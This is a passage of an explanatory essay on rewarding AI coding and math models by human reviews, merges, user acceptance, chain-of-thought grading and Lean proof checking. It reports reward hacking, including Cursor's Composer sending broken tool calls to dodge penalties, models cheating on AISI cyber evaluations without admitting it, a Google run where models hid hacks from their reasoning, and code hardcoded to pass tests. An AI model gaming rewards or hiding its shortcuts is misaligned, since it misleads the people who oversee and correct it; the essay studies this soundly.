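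Those 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. An agent's patch for such a problem may still be wrong. But if maintainers would accept more of the failed patches than METR assumed, the real gap is smaller than 24 points.

METR adds some caveats. The maintainers had no automatic checks and may have recognized some of the old human patches. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer's comments, so the results don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. Models have also improved a great deal since Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the results don't show how many patches from today's models maintainers would refuse.

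### Logical faults and matters of taste

When METR's maintainers rejected a patch, they chose among three main reasons: it didn't solve the issue or had bugs of its own, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Three patches to the earlier function, which should return the largest number in a list but returns 0 for [-3, -1], can illustrate all three. The first starts the search from −1000 instead of 0. It passes a test for [-3, -1] but fails on [-5000, -2000], so it doesn't solve the issue. The second handles every non-empty list correctly but makes the function return nothing for an empty list, which crashes another part of the program that relied on getting 0. The third works in all cases but takes fifteen lines to do what Python's built-in `max` does in one.

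The first two patches contain logical faults. The third doesn't, and whether to reject it depends on the project's standards and the maintainer's taste. Training on a plain accept-or-reject decision would give all three a reward of zero.

Decisions to accept or reject patches can hide improvements in a model. Claude 4 Opus had only a slightly higher acceptance rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches had moved from failing the tests to being rejected only for quality. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in quality. GPT-5's code was of noticeably lower quality than the Claude models'. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acceptance rose considerably, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests and, according to the maintainers, didn't solve the issue.

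The line between faults and taste isn't always clear. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a case from a benchmark built by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The task was to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that sends warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled warnings of several lines like this:

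```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

The second line goes directly to the error stream. `LOG_WARNING()` sends the first line there too, so the output is correct. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will reach that file. No test of the program's current behavior would fail, but the maintainer still treated this as a reason to refuse the patch. Some objections to quality are predictions about future logical faults, and experienced maintainers may be good at making them.

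FrontierCode distinguishes between kinds of objection. Maintainers wrote criteria in advance for patches to their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each task, and marked each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets. Each maintainer then tried to get a deliberately bad solution past the criteria, and wrote a valid but unusual one to check whether the criteria would wrongly reject it. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. FrontierCode is a test, but a developer could use similar criteria to reward correctness and style separately. However, a language model applies the code-quality criteria, which leaves room for reward hacking.

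### What merge decisions would teach a model

METR paid for its reviews, but maintainers of public projects make many real merge decisions at no cost to AI developers. The simplest way to train on these decisions would be to reward a model whenever a maintainer merges its patch.

The model would learn the conventions that most maintainers share, which is useful, but also the preferences of whichever projects supplied the most data. If maintainers test code only on simple inputs, as Wen and colleagues' reviewers did, the model could also learn to neglect complicated ones.

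Many pull requests also fail for reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 attempts by AI agents to fix problems in real projects. Maintainers merged 65.0% of them, and another 26.1% were closed without a merge. Among the closed ones, failed tests accounted for 18.1% and incorrect or incomplete fixes for 15.3%. But in 22.1%, another pull request had already solved the same issue, and 9.2% had become inactive. A training signal based on merges would therefore count a correct patch as a bad example if another fix was accepted first.

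Merged patches aren't much more reliable as examples of good code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make programs run faster. The best predictor of a merge was how the project had treated agents' earlier pull requests. The kind of fix, its description, its tests and any accompanying speed measurements didn't distinguish merged patches from rejected ones. Patches that removed code were merged more often than patches that added it. These are correlations, and a project may have merged earlier patches because the agent was well suited to it. Still, a reward model trained on such decisions could predict many of them from the project's name. The researchers recommend accounting for a project's history before using merges as a measure of quality.

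In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automatic code checker on the code before and after each of 1,210 merged Python bug fixes by AI agents. They concluded that a merge isn't a reliable sign of good code. The checker finds suspicious patterns and poor style as well as bugs, so the study doesn't measure the share of merged patches with logical faults.

### Developers' acceptance as a reward

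Some companies already train on a much quicker kind of human judgment. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor uses whether programmers accept these suggestions as a reward for reinforcement learning.

The aim is to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is high enough, say at least 25%. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

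0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model gets a higher reward in the second case by making no suggestion. The reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The training method needs users' responses to suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor spends 1.5 to 2 hours releasing each new version and collecting responses before it makes the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model mainly learned to leave out suggestions that users would have rejected, which makes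 the editor less distracting but is different from writing more correct code.

Acceptance of suggested code depends heavily on the programmer. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), a program predicted programmers' decisions correctly 61.9% of the time from the code and the suggestion, and 83.6% of the time when it was also given what the programmer was doing at that moment. The 21 participants had described their activity afterwards. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) likewise found that personal habits and project preferences help to separate accepted suggestions from rejected ones. A programmer may reject correct code because it comes at the wrong time, or accept faulty code intending to fix it.

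A model can also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting less at a time. If each line has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, all five lines of a suggestion are right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). *When to Show a Suggestion?* tested this with a model trained to predict acceptance. The researchers took correct solutions to 164 problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and had the model pick the version most likely to be accepted. When the programmer had already written at least one line, the model picked a version that ended in the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it picked a single token, such as "return" without a value. Part of this bias may come from the training data if the suggestions in it were mostly short.

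GitHub ran into the same difficulty with Copilot, a rival assistant. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. But an early model trained with reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions padded with comments, so GitHub began to penalize unnecessary comments.

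Cursor has since extended its method to Composer, a model that carries out whole tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version. In a comparison with the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

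Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as the one that reads files, so Composer learned to send broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this when the share of responses with edits fell sharply.

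Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the reward comes from real users, who object if they don't get what they want. That is true of failures users can see, but users typically respond to an edit within an hour, and a fault that appears only on unusual input may take months to cause trouble. Until then, nobody complains and the edit stays in the code, so it is rewarded as a success.

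### Review comments that sound right

A maintainer's written comments, if correct, give a model more to learn from than a decision to accept or reject. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CRJudgeBench*, collected human reviewers' comments on pull requests in popular Python projects and had experts judge whether each technical claim was true of the code.

The researchers first used rules and a language model to remove comments that made no technical claim or couldn't be checked without outside information. This left 48,027, too many to read by hand, so they examined 1,031 comments from the ten most popular projects. They resolved disagreements by discussion and excluded comments they couldn't judge reliably. Of the remaining 829, 764 were correct and 65, or about 8%, were wrong. A developer who trains a model on human review comments will therefore teach it some false claims, even if the comments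 come from well-known projects.

Sixty-five wrong comments were too few for a good test, so Pan and colleagues made 370 more by altering correct ones. They reversed the meaning of 130, for example by changing "These imports are not used" to "These imports are used". In 88 they replaced the name of a function or other piece of code with a similar name, and they attached the other 152 to the wrong place in the pull request. Three experts confirmed that every altered comment was false where it appeared.

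The test set contains 229 correct comments and 130 wrong ones. Each model could search the project's code and run commands before deciding.

| Model | Correct comments accepted | Wrong comments detected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (trained by Pan and colleagues) | 98.7% | 37.7% | 76.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.7% | 20.8% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 11.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.4% | 9.2% | 65.5% |
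| Qwen3-Coder-30B (Sentinel before training) | 87.8% | 2.3% | 56.8% |

GPT-5.5 did barely better than a program that accepted every comment, which would score 63.8%. The scoring was also lenient, because a model got credit for spotting and repairing the error in a comment even if it then approved the corrected version. The critics that OpenAI trained to review ChatGPT's code sometimes invented bugs, and these results suggest that a second model would be a weak safeguard against this.

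To train Sentinel, Pan and colleagues gave the experts' verdicts to a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which acted as a teacher. Sentinel investigated each comment without seeing the verdict. At important points, the teacher looked at what Sentinel had found so far and proposed the next step. A separate check removed proposals that were unsupported or gave the verdict away, and Sentinel trained on the rest. The teacher could also flag a case for review if the evidence contradicted the experts' verdict.

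In one case, a reviewer had written "Unused import" about a line that loads a library. Sentinel searched the file, didn't find the line, and was about to reject the comment. But the pull request had added the line, and Sentinel was searching the older version of the file. The comment was labelled correct, so the teacher directed Sentinel to the proposed changes, which showed that the program loads the library but never uses it. Sentinel thus learned to check the proposed changes, a habit that applies to other comments too. From 714 labelled comments, the method produced more than 4,600 such examples in each of two rounds.

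Training raised the share of wrong comments that Sentinel detected from 2.3% to 37.7%. Some of the gain may come from imitating a much stronger model rather than from the human verdicts, and training a version on the verdicts alone would help to separate the two. Most of the wrong comments in training and testing were artificial, so Sentinel may have learned to recognize particular alterations, such as a comment attached to the wrong file, rather than a maintainer's honest misreading of the code.

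Even if Sentinel did equally well on real mistakes, it would remove only some of them. Among 1,000 comments like those the experts judged, about 78 would be wrong. Sentinel would let through 49 of these and 910 correct ones, lowering the share of wrong comments from 7.8% to 5.1%. GPT-5.5 would lower it to 7.3%.

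## A Google training run that penalised written reasoning

A maintainer can judge a patch without knowing how its author arrived at it, whereas process supervision rewards the reasoning itself. Lightman and colleagues considered process supervision safer as well as more accurate. They argued that step labels directly reward reasoning that people endorse, and make it more likely that people can follow it. A model rewarded only for results may instead learn to get them by exploiting weaknesses in the grading.

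Safety methods sometimes make a model less capable. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, and it can discourage developers from using the methods. Lightman and colleagues described the tax as negative for process supervision, because their PRM also picked more correct answers than the reward model trained on outcomes. They didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

The safety argument assumes that the text a reviewer reads is the reasoning that produced the answer. Suppose a model remembers that the largest root of x² = 3x is 3, then writes out a factorisation. The reviewer approves the factorisation, but the reward also reinforces the recall that supplied the answer. Lightman and colleagues never used their process reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiment didn't test this assumption.

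### Does the text show how the model got its answer?

Most current models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test how much this working reveals by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when the hint changes its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes one such test by Anthropic in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning the hint.

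However, an unmentioned hint doesn't prove that the written steps are false. Exame also covers a July 2026 paper by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. The 25% and 39% figures may therefore understate how much of the real reasoning is written down.

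*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) used hints to compare models that reason in text with models that reason in internal numbers. How well an observer could detect reliance on a hint depended more on the task and on how much of the model's internals the observer could see than on which kind of model it was.

Models also leave things out of their written reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the models often didn't discuss the cheating in their chains of thought.

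### What happened in the training run

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacks, to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

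| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms | 61% less frequent |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | 26% more frequent |
| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's solutions showed more signs of hacking than before, but a developer who looked only at its words would have thought the penalty was working.

The number of hacks the model admitted to may have fallen by much less than 61%. Suppose it hacked 100 times in a given amount of work at the start, and the 26% rise means it hacked 126 times in the same amount at the end. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model may have written less about each hack it mentioned.

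### Why the reward favoured silence

Suppose a model has to write the earlier function that finds the largest number in a list, and the only tests are [2, 7, 5] and [-4, 6]. It writes code that recognises these two lists and returns 7 and 6 without comparing any numbers. In one output, the model writes in its chain of thought that the code just returns what the tests expect. Another output has exactly the same code, but its chain of thought doesn't include this remark.

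Passing the tests earns 1 in this example, and the grader subtracts 0.6 if it notices a shortcut. It notices one only if the written reasoning mentions it. (The numbers are invented.)

| Output | Tests | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Same shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Honest attempt that works | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

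The two outputs contain identical code, but reinforcement learning makes the one without the remark more likely and the one with it less likely. Honest code that works also gets a reward of 1. But on a harder problem, where an honest attempt works 30% of the time, the average reward for honest attempts is 0.3, which is lower than the reward for even the shortcut that the model admits to.

This can happen without the model intending to conceal anything. In Google's run, 11.2% of the hacks were already silent at the start, and training only had to make such outputs more common. If the grader could recognise the shortcut from the code, the versions with and without the remark would both lose 0.6, and the model would gain nothing by leaving it out.

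### How much one accidental run can show

The run shows that training can have this effect even when nobody designed it to. In a comparable run where Google hid the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so they probably don't just fade as training goes on. Google concludes that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease.

Two runs are not enough to predict how large the effect would be elsewhere. In a separate comparison, Golechha, Black and Bloom, who work at AISI, trained one model with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting point, and another without it. Both learned to hack, but only the model trained without the penalty wrote reasoning that matched what it did. An ordinary training setting, or chance, could therefore change the result considerably. Google's percentages also leave out any hacks that its analysis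 failed to detect.

Google's penalty discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts and was not a human review of its logic. PRM800K's reviewers judged whether each step was correct and reasonable, so they would reject a false step whether or not the model admitted doubt about it. The Google run is therefore not direct evidence that step labels teach models to hide things. But reviewers could create a similar incentive if they marked down a step that admits to a guess and approved the same guess when stated confidently.

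OpenAI had already deliberately studied pressure on written reasoning. In *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025, its researchers used one model to read the chain of thought of another that was working on code. This could catch far more hacking than checking actions and outputs alone. They then made the monitoring model's verdict part of the reward. Light pressure made the agents more capable and better behaved, but the blogger thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that models learned to hide their intentions when the pressure was strong enough.

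Accidents of this kind don't always do measurable damage. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its released models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour), but OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

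OpenAI still aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Google has a similar policy and avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The reason is that penalising a model for admitting its intention to cheat can deprive the developer of a useful warning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model that writes down this intention is easier to monitor than one that omits it.

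### Training models to admit shortcuts

Some researchers think developers should train the chain of thought, provided they encourage disclosure. In July 2025, Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* described a method from the company Scale that teaches a model to acknowledge when a cue in the question influences it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. The researchers then rewarded models for following cues to wrong answers. All the models learned to do this, but those already taught to acknowledge cues almost always admitted it, while standard models usually didn't. The researchers also tested cues they had left out of the earlier training, so the models hadn't just memorised which ones to mention.

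The model still gives the wrong answer, but a reviewer now has a reason to distrust it. This benefit could disappear if the developer later penalised the admissions, as Google did by accident.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) takes a broader approach by training models to keep information about their output in the written reasoning. The training uses no labels for bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. It substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, including some that had trained under direct pressure from a monitor. It also made the behaviour of models that hadn't lost it easier to predict on three safety benchmarks. So whether training on written reasoning makes it less informative depends on what the training rewards.

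### Grading a proof as the finished product

A developer can grade a written proof without running into this problem. If the user asked for a proof, the proof is the product, and a reviewer can check every line without knowing how the model found it. For example, rewriting x² = 3x as x(x − 3) = 0 is valid even if the model remembered the answer first.

A model trained against a proof grader, as DeepSeek's was, can still learn to write errors that the grader misses. Those errors remain in the proof, where a more careful reader could find them. But when a model leaves an admission out of its reasoning, the text may contain no trace of it.

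If a model explains why its function returns the largest number in any list, a reader can check the explanation against the function. But the reader usually can't check the model's explanation of why it chose to write the function that way, so rewarding explanations of motives mainly teaches the model to give reasons that reviewers like.

In PRM800K, each solution was both the model's working and its finished answer. Today's reasoning models usually write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer. A developer can ask for a complete proof in the answer, have reviewers label its steps, and leave the chain of thought ungraded. Grading the answer may still put indirect pressure on the chain of thought, because the same model writes both. thezvi suggests such pressure as one possible reason why monitoring is becoming harder.

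### How much models do without writing it down

Reviewers can only label the steps that a model writes, and newer models can solve hard problems with fewer written steps. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

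One of AISI's tests used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models in the test solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

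OpenAI found the same trend in its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, in a November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that greater capability only partly explains the trend, and that model design, training methods and the wish to save computing power also matter, since long written reasoning takes time and money. Wang and colleagues also caution that a model's ability to change what it writes doesn't prove that it intends to deceive.

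Design changes could reduce the written record further. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, published by Understanding AI, describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets models think for longer before they produce each piece of the chain of thought. This seems to make them more capable, but may make their reasoning harder for people to follow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had warned that the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning might be fragile, and urged developers to consider the effect on monitoring when they make such decisions.

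This is a bigger problem for Lightman and colleagues' safety argument than Google's accident, because better grading can't fix it. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, a reviewer can check whether its written steps are sound, but not whether the model used them.

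## Machine-checked proofs and what is left for a human reader

A reader can check a written proof line by line, and if the proof is in Lean, a program can check it instead. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results, but fewer than half came with a Lean proof, so people had to read the rest.

### 722 manuscripts and a wrong sign

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that asked for a full solution even if the problem was open. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

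About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure of about 42%, which is a share of the main results rather than of the papers. OpenAI has said it will keep adding formal proofs.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. The withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs, as thezvi points out. Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign and anything that depended on it.

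Accounts differ on who found the error. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts. Outside readers and the company may have been checking the same papers at the same time.

Mathematicians have mostly divided the reading by specialty. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found even the 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

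Readers could not follow some of the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The mathematician also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. Without a formal proof or an expert's reading, readers have little reason to trust ChatGPT's verdict more than the paper.

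thezvi argues that the model must be good at checking its own work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have turned up. That is reasonable for papers that experts have read to the end, but an unreadable paper can keep an error for a long time. The 17 papers that OpenAI withdrew or revised on the first day were 2.4% of the total, and this is a minimum. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most of the results would probably prove correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

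Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the roughly 3,600 problems that the model failed to solve. That number matters for judging the informal proofs. Suppose the model wrote a wrong proof for each of these problems, and an automatic grader with a hypothetical false positive rate of 2% decided which ones to publish. The grader would let through about 72 wrong proofs, while Lean would let through none, however many problems the model tried.

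OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the old ones public, according to Free Press Journal. Each pair of versions shows a faulty proof and its repair. Developers usually pay experts to produce this kind of training data, but some of the experts here are working for free. Infobae reports that the Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI.

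### How Lean checks an inference

The solver who divided x² = 3x by x without checking that x isn't 0 couldn't have done this in Lean. Here is a valid version of the argument, using a theorem from Lean's mathematical library:

```
theorem root (x : ℝ) (h : x * x = 3 * x) (hx : x ≠ 0) : x = 3 :=
  mul_right_cancel₀ hx h
```

The first line states that a real number x equals 3 if x² = 3x (assumption `h`) and x is not 0 (assumption `hx`). The second line proves this using a library theorem that cancels a common factor from both sides of an equation, provided the factor isn't 0.

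Lean's kernel, the small program that does the checking, handles this proof in three steps:

1. It looks up what the library theorem needs, which is evidence that the factor isn't 0 and an equation with that factor on both sides.
2. It confirms that `hx` and `h` are exactly these two things.
3. It confirms that the result, x = 3, is what the statement promised.

If the solver leaves out `hx`, the evidence in step 1 is missing and Lean rejects the proof. This is correct because x could then be 0. The solver could still prove that x is either 0 or 3. The kernel has checked the library theorem's proof in the same way, along with the proofs it depends on, down to the axioms.

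The writer of a machine-checked proof doesn't have to be reliable. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this already lets mathematicians who have never met build on each other's work, because they don't have to take each other's proofs on faith. A developer can accept a proof from a language model for the same reason.

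The kernel could have a bug, and Lean has had some. But *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. The article describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude's help and announced in November 2026. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared full confidence in it the day after the announcement.

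A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem. Users can write `sorry` in place of a missing argument, which produces only a warning, or add an axiom that assumes what they want to prove. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns that many newcomers who generate Lean proofs with AI may not know about such pitfalls, and recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory and checking each proof against them with other programs, SafeVerify and Comparator. This catches cases where a model has changed the theorem to an easier one.

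### A reward without a human verdict

To train on Lean proofs, a developer fixes a statement, has the model write a proof, and gives a reward of 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 otherwise. This is outcome supervision, but the outcome depends on every step, because the kernel rejects a proof with an invalid step even if the conclusion is right. The model therefore gets no reward for the "miracle steps" that grading against an answer key would let through. Nobody has to label the steps, and when a proof fails, Lean's error message usually shows where.

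A proof checker's reward remains reliable when the model makes many attempts, whereas a fallible reviewer becomes more likely to pass a faulty one. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that a model's hallucinations in proofs do no harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

AI developers have used machine-checked proofs in training for several years. OpenAI built an early prover that learned to solve high-school olympiad problems in Lean, and Google DeepMind used Lean to train the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A paper on that system appeared in Nature in November 2025, according to the timeline on the Lean website.

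A reward of 0 or 1 has drawbacks too. A model that never finds a proof earns 0 on every attempt and has nothing to learn from, so the developer needs problems the model can sometimes solve. The kernel also doesn't check style. In a post quoted by skybrian, Buzzard describes reading a Lean proof that an OpenAI employee had steered ChatGPT to write in June 2026, of a counterexample to an Erdős conjecture. He found some of the code decent and some horrible, but soon saw that it did contain a proof.

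Until recently, the main obstacle to machine-checking proofs was the time people needed to translate mathematics into Lean. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) uses a rule of thumb of 40 hours per page of an undergraduate textbook and assumes that research is 20 times harder. By this estimate, translating OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, would have taken people 132,800 hours (40 × 20 × 166). OpenAI's verification took 17 hours. The comparison is very rough, since it compares hours of human labour with elapsed machine time, and the Lean proof later turned out not to follow the paper.

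### A correct proof of what?

Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement. The one step left for people is to read that statement and decide whether it matches what the mathematicians meant and addresses the question that matters. This takes much less reading than checking the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs and 249 pages of text. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that the formal proofs let readers trust Lean's kernel instead of the model.

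Those statements can be short and still mislead, because their meaning depends on definitions elsewhere. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. If someone writes a − b = 0 to mean that a and b are equal, the formal statement is also true whenever a is smaller than b. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they make a theorem true whatever it concludes. No number is both less than 0 and greater than 1, for example, so any theorem about such numbers is true. A model that trains on statements like this can earn rewards by finding the contradiction, without learning the mathematics they were meant to cover.

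The Riemann hypothesis is a relatively easy case for a human reader. Lean's library has for years contained a statement of it that is only a few lines long. The statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so it is assigned an arbitrary one. A reader has to understand details like this, but can skip the 17 million lines.

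In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Proving existence is part of another famous problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a committee of five physicists initially held back the 1,147-page proof. The committee later released the Lean code. Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the theorem is much weaker than the announcement suggested. The theorem shows that a series of approximations to the theory has a limit, but not that the limit has the properties the problem requires, and the official description of the problem excludes this kind of existence. (Similarly, one can pick terms from the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … that settle on a single value, but whether that value is 0 or 1 depends on the terms picked.) The kernel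 can't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about what the problem requires.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that a written proof published alongside it is correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times. The Lean code therefore confirms the paper's conclusion but not the steps that lead to it.

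Lean doesn't check where an argument came from either. One of the August results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in very high-dimensional spaces. According to Scientific American, the proof depends on an argument that the paper presented as its own, but a human reader noticed that the argument had first appeared in a 2016 paper by a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator.

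### Who reviews the statements

In some projects, people now work only on the theorem statements. For a public leaderboard on the Lean website, people carefully review each new problem before it enters the benchmark, and Comparator verifies the solutions automatically. Xena's *Formalising modern research mathematics in real time* links to a related project, in which Buzzard's postdocs wrote Lean statements of 50 recent theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Because the postdocs did the translation, an AI system that proves one of these theorems can't have made it easier by mistranslating it.

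Definitions are harder to review because so much depends on them. The company Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of Lean. In Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, stresses that the definitions must not conflict with each other. But consistent definitions can still describe something other than what mathematicians have in mind. A large library offers some protection, because a wrong definition would probably make some expected theorems about it impossible to prove.

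### Specifying a sorting function

For a program, the formal statement is a specification, which says what the program must do on every input. Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order, with equal numbers allowed. A model could write this:

```
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the function meets the specification, and the proof is trivial. The table shows what happens as the developer adds requirements.

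| The output must be in order and … | A function that meets this | Output for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
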